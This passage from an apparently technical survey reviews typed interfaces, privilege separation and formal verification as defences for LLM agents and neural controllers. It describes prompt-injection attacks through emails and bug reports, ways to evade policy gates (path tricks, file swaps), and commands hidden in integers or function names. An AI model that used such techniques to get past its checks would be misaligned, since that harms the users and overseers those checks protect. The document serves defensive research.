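With these rules alone, a single untrusted email in the context would bar the planner from most useful actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore puts a tool's result into an opaque variable whenever adding it to the context would raise the planner's label, and leaves everything else visible. For example, the planner's context might contain an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body. If the planner needs information from the body, it can query a quarantined model and specify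 the type of the answer, which constrained decoding enforces.

The type then becomes part of the label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

true/false ⊑ one of "a", "b", "c" ⊑ string

The sign ⊑ means "at or below". A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. A yes or no drawn from untrusted public text has the label ((U, L), bool). The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept this label for a consequential action because the untrusted text has contributed at most one bit. A free-text answer from the same source has the label ((U, L), string), which the policy refuses.

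Costa and colleagues work through a request to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES fetches the emails and hides their text from the planner. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the planner reads only this answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can decide whether an event appears and can fill it with nonsense, but can't get the planner to forward the user's mail.

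One weakness of the lattice is that its labels don't record how many answers a planner has opened. Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so a planner that has opened twenty true/false answers still has the type "bool" in its label, although twenty bits have reached it. The one-bit limit applies to each answer, so limiting the total requires counting, as *Trident* does with its budgets.

CaMeL's capabilities can record more than a position in a lattice. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, describes the trade-off. Richer metadata can express constraints that a simple comparison of labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. With lattice labels, one rule can cover the whole system.

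### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that no step in a particular sequence may copy secret content to a public place. Formally, let g be the combined effect of that sequence on stored data. If two data stores, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on everything public.

The definition holds g fixed, so it ignores what an observer could learn from which sequence the agent carried out, even though a secret may have determined that sequence. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo and then calls two public tools, a weather report and a news feed, in an order that depends on the memo. Neither call has an argument for the confidentiality policy to check, but anyone who sees both calls learns one bit about the memo. The model also leaves out timing and the size of network packets.

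Non-interference, a stronger property, would cover the order of calls, but it would in effect stop an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and they point out that web browsers and an Android privacy monitor made the same compromise. For an attack by email, the one-bit rule deliberately allows an indirect flow, because an untrusted yes or no decides whether the calendar tool runs.

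Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The labels alone were enough to stop these attacks, so the hidden variables mainly keep the agent useful. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. It completed fewer travel tasks, where many tools may run in an untrusted context anyway.

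These results don't test the type lattice or the one-bit rule, a well-argued proposal, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the tested planner. They omitted it because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Tasks need a typed answer when their next step depends on hidden data. Such tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of both the banking and the chat tasks.

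Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's example of the hostile bug report, the footer may still fool the model into reading the file of secrets. But the file's contents are labeled "private", which makes the whole context private, and the tool that posts public comments then cannot run unless a person approves. FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it. This default is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and Microsoft has asked users whether to change it. The quarantined model's output stays untrusted, and the announcement mentions no exception for yes-or-no answers.

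### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob and colleagues did test typed answers, in a design they published in September 2025 and revised in May 2026. The quarantined model sends the privileged model a "handoff" containing only the four types they permit. They tried the design on the shopping and scheduling agents described earlier, and on an agent that fixes bugs in open-source software.

The bug-fixing agent was the hardest to design. An ordinary agent reads the bug report and edits the code. In the split version, the quarantined model reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It then hands off one of 52 kinds of bug, one of three repair sizes, and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region has a file number, first and last lines, and one of eight roles, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior". A planning model that has never seen the report uses the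 handoff to write three repair plans in plain English. A judge model that has seen the report compares them and may return only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then writes the repair from the handoff and the winning plan.

The three plans are free text, but they can't contain the attacker's words, because the model that wrote them received only the handoff and clean code. The judge can use anything in the untrusted report, but its choice among the three plans carries less than 1.6 bits.

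Results from the May 2026 revision:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, split | Attacks successful, ordinary | Attacks successful, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping test used 500 requests on a simulated store, where even the ordinary agent usually bought the wrong thing. The scheduling test used 100 pairs of invented people. The split did not measurably reduce performance in either test, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the decision requires.

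In a test on 180 real bug reports, the split agent fixed fewer bugs than the ordinary agent because a report's explanation of what went wrong often doesn't fit into line numbers and categories. The first version of the paper reported an even larger drop, from 49.7% to 14.6%, so the split agent kept 29% of the ordinary agent's success rate in that version and 66% in the revision. Jacob and colleagues expect stronger models to help further. They also report that finding a workable handoff for this task took considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs, which is a burden for anyone who has to design one for each new job.

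### Form without separation

Cheng and Tsao used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to test whether a simpler design, a single agent that puts what it reads into a fixed format, gives the same protection. They tried three defences against the 649 contest attacks that had succeeded on a single gpt-5-mini agent. The first was a single agent that wrote its summary of the emails as JSON. The second had two agents, a reader that could not send email and an actor that could send email but saw only the reader's summary. The third used both two agents and JSON.

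| Attacker's task | Attacks | JSON only | Two agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email, 2 messages in view | 149 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Send an email, 10 messages in view | 211 | 14.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Send an email, 10 messages and a document search | 116 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Send out a confidential budget figure | 173 | 28.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 649 | 14.18% | 0.31% | 0% |

A fixed output format is a weak defense on its own because it limits only what the agent writes in one place. The model that fills in the format has already read the attacker's text and still has the email tool, so it can produce a flawless JSON summary and then send the email the attacker asked for. Splitting the agent removes the email tool from the model that reads untrusted text, and nothing in that text can restore its access.

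The form was also loose. It had fields for sender, subject, a summary of the body and action items, and the last two held free text. Injected content turned up in 63.7% of the summaries that reached the actor in the full design. A validator searched the summaries for suspicious phrases, but Cheng and Tsao had set it to record its findings without blocking anything. They argue that injected content does less harm once a summary has removed the persuasive framing around it. That may be true, but it depends on how models behave, and the form's structure does not guarantee it.

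The 649 attacks include only ones that had worked once, and since models are partly random, some would have failed on a second try even with no defence. JSON may therefore have helped less than the drop to 14.18% suggests. Adding JSON to the two-agent design stopped two more attacks out of 649, which could easily be chance. The contestants wrote their attacks for a single agent, so none was designed to survive a summary and influence a second model. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they tested no such adaptive attacks. The ablation is good evidence that separation matters more than format, but it can't show what a narrow type adds to separation, because every version let free text through.

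### Typing the action

A type can also restrict the requests a model sends to the computer. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and puts a policy gate between the agent and the operating system. The gate, a conventional program with 17 rules, checks each proposed action before a separate program carries it out. The agent may submit an ordinary command line or a structured intent, which is a record with an operation from a closed list, full file paths and typed arguments.

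With the record, the gate doesn't have to interpret command lines, which can refer to the same file in many ways. An attacker can evade a rule that looks for a forbidden name by writing a path relative to the current folder, using an old-style short name or assembling the name from pieces.

Jing measured how often attacks of this sort got through:

| Configuration | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
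| No gate | 117 | 98.3% |
| Gate on command lines | 117 | 43.6% |
| Gate on structured intents only | 18 | 22.2% |
| Full design, both kinds of input | 117 | 30.8% |
| Full design with sandbox | 117 | 7.7% |

The encouraging figure for structured intents is based on only the 18 attacks that applied to that configuration, 4 of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 45%, so the true rate could be as high as that of the gate on command lines. A typed record makes the agent's request clear, but whether to grant it still depends on the rules.

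The largest improvement Jing could attribute to a single mechanism came from the sandbox, an operating-system restriction on where a program may write. The 7.7% rate comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect. That rate is similar, but the attacks that took effect were not the ones the model had predicted.

The full design with the sandbox also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The sandbox caused all six refusals, which Jing traces to a mismatch between it and the policy gate. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder as well as the workspace, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own folder. Better coordination between the two should prevent some of these refusals, which have little to do with types.

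A check on a typed description gives little protection if the system later acts on something else. Jing found this fault, among others, in its first implementation, which approved the intent but let the agent swap the file it referred to before that file ran. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing now ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets it be used only once.

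### Whether an integer can carry an instruction

Even a standard 64-bit integer can hold a short command, contrary to what Jacob and colleagues say about integers. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* uses the example of "rm -rf *", a command that deletes files. It has eight characters, so it fits exactly at one byte per character. A language model receives the integer's digits as text, and capable models can decode character codes into letters.

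The attack would work only if the privileged model decoded a number that nobody had asked it to decode, and then obeyed the result. That seems unlikely, but these designs are meant to avoid relying on what a model is unlikely to do. The experiments don't settle whether such an attack could work, because each used one fixed attack in plain English, written for the undefended agent. Their 0% result confirms only that plain English doesn't get through. Limiting the integer's range removes the doubt about encoded instructions.

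The danger of a message depends on more than its capacity. One suggestion in the catalogue of six designs is to let a coding agent see untrusted documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, and offers the 29-character name run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance as one that might cause havoc. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits. In a project with 5,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a handoff from the bug-fixing agent carries about 34 bits if it lists one suspicious region and about 171 if it lists five. The function name has almost the same capacity as the five regions, but it is far more dangerous because a language model reads it as words.

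FIDES and type-directed privilege separation rank types by different standards, and a careful designer would apply both. Costa and colleagues judge a type by how much information it can carry, which puts an unlimited integer next to a string. Jacob and colleagues judge it by whether a model could read its value as an instruction.

A vetted list can also let an attacker choose what the planner does. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could choose the planner's next task from a list such as "schedule meeting", "out-of-office reply" and "forward email". An attacker who gets the quarantined model to answer "forward email" has given the planner an instruction. The attacker can't add new instructions because the designer wrote the list in advance, but this helps only if every entry is acceptable when an attacker picks it. It is usually safer to have the quarantined model choose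 from a list of facts about a message, such as whether it mentions a date, than from a list of tasks.

### Well-typed lies

An attacker can still send a false value of the right type. Jacob and colleagues leave this outside their definition of prompt injection because a lie doesn't replace the agent's task with another one. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that their attack success rates don't count lies. In the test of the bug-fixing agent, an attack counted as successful only if the unwanted file appeared. Suppose an attacker persuades the quarantined model to report lines 40 to 60 of the login code as a case of "improper permissions". The privileged model would then look for a fault in sound security code and might weaken it, but the test would record no attack because the unwanted file didn't appear.

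The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has agents record what a user has authorised in a structured form called a mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to the protocol, 10 of which lead it to create, accept or carry out mandates that differ in meaning from what the user intended. In many of these, the attacker puts hostile text into the agent's context earlier, for instance through a tool's description, without touching the mandate itself. The agent then fills in a valid mandate with the attacker's wishes as though they were the user's. Several agents can also produce a bad mandate together by taking steps that are each valid but in combination exceed what the user wanted.

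Passing a check can make false information more credible. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that receives a tool's output in the correct format and forwards it to a second agent, which assumes the first has vetted the contents. FIDES guards against this by keeping the origin in the label, so a yes or no from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted wherever it goes. In the bug-fixing agent, by contrast, everything the planning model produces from the handoff is treated as safe. That is correct with respect to injected commands, but a plan based on false information in the handoff may still be bad.

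Labels help only if they are correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the planner the amounts, which were labelled as trusted. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, and no policy blocked the change. Because the sender chooses the amount of a payment, an attacker could perhaps have triggered the password change just by sending the user an unusually large sum.

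## What can be proved at the boundary

A narrow type determines which messages can reach a receiver, but someone still has to show that the receiver responds acceptably to all of them. Testers can sometimes do this by sending every message. When there are too many to send, a proof may still cover them all if someone can define "acceptable" precisely.

### Trying every message

Suppose the receiver is a conventional program that always gives the same response to the same message and keeps no state between messages. If the message type allows only 10,000 messages, a tester can try them all in seconds, and the result is as good as a proof. This isn't possible when the receiver accepts any 200-character text, because there are too many texts to try.

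Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical if the receiver's response depends on earlier messages. The tester then has to try every sequence of messages, and each additional message multiplies the number of sequences by 10,000.

| Messages in the exchange | Possible exchanges | Time at 1 ms per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 100 million | 28 hours |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

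Testing the receiver's states instead of its histories avoids this problem. If its memory has only 50 possible states, there are 500,000 pairs of a state and a message, which take about eight minutes to test. If every pair produces an acceptable response and leaves the receiver in one of the 50 states, the receiver is safe in exchanges of any length. Programs called model checkers automate this kind of search, but it is practical only when there are few states. A receiver that remembers 32 independent yes-or-no facts has about 4.3 billion states, and testing them all would take over 1,300 years. A language model that keeps the whole conversation in its context has a different state for every history, so testing its states takes as many tests as testing its histories.

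Random sampling causes a different problem, because a message that gets a good response once can fail on a later run. If a message causes no failure in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing 10,000 messages this way takes 30 million runs, or nearly a year at one second each. Even then, an attacker who can resend a message many times may trigger a rare failure that the tests missed.

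Fixing the random choices in advance makes a neural network more repeatable, but not fully. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes inputs that made a network break a rule on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

### Five numbers in, one of five answers out

Enumeration also fails when a message contains numbers that can take many values. Five 32-bit numbers total 160 bits, which allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations. A proof can sometimes still cover all of them. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

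ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its rules originally filled a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use.

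Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no number of simulations could rule out a bad response between the tested points, and they built a tool that could do so.

The tool relies on the networks being simple. Each has 300 nodes that output max(0, x), so a node passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fixing which nodes pass their input on reduces the network to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex can solve. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Reluplex extends simplex to start with values that violate the max rule at some nodes and repair them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a node only when repeated repairs of that node have failed.

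A tiny network from the paper illustrates the procedure. It has one input x between 0 and 1, one node that computes max(0, x), another that computes max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. To check whether the output can reach 0.5, the tool starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The equations then require the node for x to output 0.5 as well, which breaks the max rule because that node's input is still zero. The tool sets that input to 0.5, which makes x equal 0.5. Every rule now holds, so the tool has found an answer without splitting. A second question is whether the output can exceed 1. The other node always outputs zero because −x is never positive, so the output equals x, which proves that it stays at or below 1 for every x in the range.

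To verify a property of ACAS Xu, the tool searches in the same way for an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
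| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | all proved | 83 hours |

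The completed checks took about ten days of computing. The two properties were violated for different reasons. For property 8, the tool found a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they are meant to favour repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict, which shows that it is easy to write the wrong requirement even for five inputs whose meaning everybody knows.

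These proofs have two limits. The tool used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that keep the error small but don't guarantee a correct result. The properties also cover only the network's advice, so a proof that it recommends a strong right turn doesn't show that turning right avoids the collision. That also depends on how both aircraft move.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete in general. A method that worked quickly on every network could therefore be used to solve many other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. The result is about the worst case, and tools have since become much faster on the networks that engineers want to check.

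### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine test. The 2025 competition included 186 checks of them, each limited to 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven tools completed every check, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware.

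Unlike Reluplex, today's leading tools start with the permitted range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain every value each node can take. The resulting output range is usually wider than the true range, but if every value in it satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again on each. Graphics processors can work on many pieces at once.

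*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which several universities develop, won again. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code ("vibe coding"), finished less than 3% behind.

A verification tool is part of the trusted code, and some tools make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum 58 times. NeuralSAT and nnenum had been among the three tools with perfect results on ACAS Xu the year before. The 2025 competition also included 50 problems built so that every property was false, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18.

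The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. They have already dealt with a simpler weakness. The format for writing properties had no formal grammar until 2026, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The format's new version has a grammar, strict typing and ready-made parsers, as language-theoretic security recommends for any interface.

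### When the input is a picture

The results are much weaker for networks that take images as input. The table gives the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN, which made no errors on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Input numbers | Network parameters | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
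| Small photographs, transformer networks | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed all three image benchmarks and left out problems that a basic method could already verify, so the results understate what the tools can do. But these networks are tiny by current standards.

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. About 5% of 60,000 checks hit the time limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The most accurate classifier labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify only 60%.

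Speed may be the lesser problem, because the certified property is weak. This property, local robustness, means that no small change to a particular photograph alters its label. The proof for the 85% classifier allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 steps out of 255. Such a proof covers only images nearly identical to one photograph, and a picture of the same object taken a minute later will usually differ by more than that.

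Nobody can write a formula for the set of all pixel grids that show a pedestrian, so engineers can't prove what they would prefer to prove, that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in view. ACAS Xu is verifiable partly because another system has already turned radar signals or pictures into five meaningful numbers, so a condition like "the intruder is directly ahead" is just a range of angles.

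Text raises the same difficulty. One competition benchmark uses questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points, and asked whether the small network classified every point in the box correctly. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 433 and disproving it in 647. Even where the property held, the proof covers only the small network, and a new rewording might fall outside the box.

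One way to avoid the problem is to replace the camera with a second neural network that draws pictures. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark that does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The drawing network receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes its picture to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, and six of the seven tools completed all 60 checks. The proofs apply to every picture the drawing network can produce, but those pictures may leave out a puddle or a faded line that a real camera would record.

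### Proving the controller without the camera

Assume-guarantee reasoning leaves the picture out of the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the taxiing aircraft. The aircraft uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that turns a picture of the taxiway into two numbers, the distance from the centre line in metres and the heading error in degrees. A conventional controller uses these numbers to steer.

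They divide the system at this two-number interface. M₁ is the controller together with the physical movement of the aircraft, and M₂ is the camera together with the network. P is the property to prove, for example that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A is an assumption about the numbers that cross the interface. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

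- **Controller premise:** ⟨A, M₁, P⟩
- **Camera premise:** ⟨true, M₂, A⟩
- **Conclusion:** ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The sign ∥ means the two parts run together, and "true" means nothing is assumed. In words, if the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the estimates satisfy A, and the camera and network always satisfy A, then the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the controller premise works. Suppose the taxiway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line. At each step the controller steers the aircraft back by half its estimated offset, and the wind pushes it by up to 2 metres in either direction. If x is the true offset, e the error in the estimate and w the push, the new offset is

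x − (x + e)/2 + w = x/2 − e/2 + w

Let A be the assumption that the error is never more than 6 metres. Under A, an aircraft that starts a step within 10 metres of the line ends it at most 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 metres from the line. The same holds for every later step, so the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. The argument requires no facts about pixels or neural networks, so it applies to any camera system whose error stays within the bound.

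The 6-metre bound is simple but stricter than necessary, because some large errors do no harm. At the right-hand edge, overestimating the offset by 20 metres only makes the aircraft steer well back towards the middle, whereas underestimating it by 7 metres can let the aircraft run off. On the centre line, an error of up to 16 metres in either direction is safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which rules out only errors that could make the system unsafe. They model M₁ as a finite set of states and add an error state for leaving the taxiway. An algorithm then works backwards and marks every state from which the aircraft could reach the error state whatever the camera system did next. It also merges states that look the same from the interface, and treats a merged state as an error if any of its members is one. Removing the error states leaves all the safe sequences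 of positions and estimates. They prove that the complete system is safe if and only if the camera and network produce only these sequences. Before this analysis, they check the controller with perfect estimates, which exposes faults unrelated to vision.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the camera premise infeasible to prove, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera, the light and the weather precisely. They therefore suggest using the assumption as a monitor on the network's outputs during operation, and as a requirement for training and testing it. Runtime assurance deals with what an aircraft should do when the monitor detects a violation.

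To check the weakest assumption, the monitor would have to compare estimates with true positions, but the aircraft uses a camera because its true position is unknown. Without another sensor, the monitor must judge safety from the estimates alone, so it has to reject every sequence that could be unsafe from some position consistent with its observations. In the simplified example, an aircraft at the right-hand edge is safe only if the estimate puts it at least 4 metres to the right, and one at the left-hand edge only if the estimate puts it at least 4 metres to the left, so no estimate is safe if the aircraft could be at either edge. Such a monitor can easily be too strict to use, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate how often it would reject a sequence, using error rates measured on the actual network.

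*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) bases its analysis on such probabilities. It sorts TaxiNet's outputs into a small number of discrete positions and models the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft violates one of two safety properties chosen by the industrial partner. This result is only as good as the sample of pictures used to estimate the error rates, and a change in the weather could make it wrong.

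### Contracts for perception

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses a similar idea for aircraft that land by camera. A perception contract states how far the vision system's estimates may be from the true values, and engineers assume this limit holds when they prove properties of the whole aircraft. Other researchers have applied such contracts to groups of drones that use vision to stay in formation.

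An engineer can also derive a component's contract from those of its neighbours. *Pacti* (2023), a software tool for this purpose, includes the example of a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The object detector reports a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and the controller has a separate sub-controller for each report. Given the car's safety contract and the controller's contract, the tool uses an operation called the quotient to compute the specification that the detector has to meet. It doesn't determine whether the detector's network meets that specification.

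A network will rarely satisfy such a contract every time. If it stays within the permitted error on 99.9% of pictures and the camera takes 30 a second, it will violate the contract about once every 33 seconds on average. Many of these violations will be harmless because the next picture corrects them, but the rule as stated needs an assumption that always holds. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023), which builds a contract-based model of a taxiing aircraft from its requirements down to its controls, lists reasoning about uncertain contracts among the problems still to solve.

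Proving both premises would have another benefit. According to *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, an essay on formal verification, joining the proofs of neighbouring parts exposes any misunderstanding between them. If the controller's engineers assumed an error of at most 6 metres and the camera's engineers could prove only 8, the combined proof would fail. If it succeeded, people would have to check only the outermost statements, such as what counts as leaving the taxiway and how the hardware behaves. This works well for the message filters on the CASE drone, whose contracts assume nothing about their input. It doesn't yet work for TaxiNet, because the bound on the estimates is an unproved statement in the middle of the system.

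### Who sends what to whom

The proofs so far concern what a component does with a message. Type-checking can also establish which components exchange messages, the order of those messages, and their types. These facts are easier to prove because they don't depend on what any model computes.

A session type describes a whole conversation between two programs. Suppose two assistants negotiate a meeting. One side's type is "send a list of slots, then receive either *accept* and stop, or *decline* and start again". The other side's type is the same with "send" and "receive" swapped. A compiler checks that the types match and that each program follows its own. Neither side can then receive a message of an unexpected type, and the two can't get stuck waiting for each other to send. A program that takes part in several conversations at once may still get stuck between them unless the type system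 is stricter.

Session types can also limit the growth in possible exchanges that makes testing hard. A list of up to three slots in canonical form carries about 15.3 bits. If the type allows only three rounds of proposals, the lists can carry about 46 bits in total, but if it allows "start again" indefinitely, the total has no upper limit.

*A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) applies related ideas to groups of language models. In the paper's language, plumbing, a developer describes how the models are connected, and a compiler checks the connections before anything runs. Every channel has a type, and a program compiles only if the output type of each component matches the input type of the next. The compiler can also detect some deadlocks. An operation called a barrier waits for one message from each of two channels and passes them on as a pair. Waites plans to build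 session types on this operation.

In one of Waites's examples, three models write a cover letter for a job application. A composer drafts the letter from the applicant's documents, a checker compares the draft with those documents, and a critic that should not see the documents judges whether the letter is persuasive. A failed check or a score below 85 sends the draft back to the composer. Waites points out that the types, not an instruction in a prompt, keep the documents from the critic.

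This is true of the connections but not of the information they carry. The checker's message to the critic has three fields: a true/false verdict, a commentary and the draft. The last two are free text, so the checker could paste the applicant's entire CV into the commentary and the program would still be well typed. The compiler also doesn't show that the process ends. If the critic never gives a score of 85, the draft keeps circulating until the budget runs out. In another example, a judge gradually makes two debating models less random so that they will agree. Waites says that whether this works is an open research question.

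A type system can also enforce rules about who must have received what before a message can be sent. Adams and Schupp (2019), in *Constructing Independently Verifiable Privacy-Compliant Type Systems for Message Passing between Black-Box Components*, use an example from American law, under which a website may receive a child's personal information only after a parent has received the privacy policy and consented. Their method places an interface program in front of each participant and adds two kinds of message. A certified message contains data that only a named recipient can open, and a proof message shows that a participant has received something. The interface can build a certified message containing the child's information only if it has proof that the website holds the parent's consent, and one containing the consent only if it has proof that the parent has received the policy.

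Adams and Schupp prove that the rules hold if every message passes the type check, whatever code the website runs. This suits AI components, which are just as opaque. But their model doesn't cover how to build the two kinds of message, though they suggest using encryption and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else). The theorem also assumes that each message's content matches its type. If the consent form had a comment box containing the child's address, the system would treat the address as consent.

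### Agents that write typed programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) type-checks an agent's actions. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it may have on the outside world. The developer chooses the type in advance. The system checks each program against it before running the program and returns any type error to the model, which tries again.

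Suppose a developer builds a calculator by asking a model for programs whose type is a plain integer. If a user tells it to delete all the files on the server and then work out a factorial, the model may well write a program that does both. The system rejects that program before it runs, because deleting files is an effect and a program with effects can't have the type of a plain integer. For useful work, the developer defines a type that allows a few chosen effects. An agent can call further agents, which remain bound by the same type or a stricter one.

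Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call a model. The proof treats the model as a function that could return any program. It replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the answer and runs it. This function is well typed, so the language's guarantees cover it. The agent can therefore rely on decades of work on programming languages, but it also depends on the compiler and on excluding the language's known loopholes.

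To test this on an assistant for a workplace chat service, they combined it with an existing library that tracks where data came from, much as FIDES does with its labels. Recent models resisted all 105 planted attacks even without the library's rules, so the researchers simulated total success by the attacker, replacing the instructions of any agent that read hostile text with the text itself. In 735 such runs per model, no attack achieved its goal with the rules on, compared with 16% to 42% with the rules off, depending on the model. The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

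Amazon's Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, go further and write the program that runs the agents in Lean, so that they can prove theorems about the code itself. They prove that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it, and that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's own folders. They also list what each theorem leaves out. The path theorem, for example, covers only the text of the path, so the software has to check while running whether a shortcut inside the folders leads somewhere else. In their design, hostile text can change a model's requests but cannot expand its permissions.

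Such guarantees have little to do with the content, which is clearest in a test of factual accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had an agent compile bibliographies on topics in computer science. Its type allowed it to write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of publications. Of the 925 entries it wrote, none had a false author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with web search. But an agent that answered a request for papers on privacy with 50 genuine papers on computer graphics would also have passed the type check.

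## Checking commands at run time in aircraft and robots

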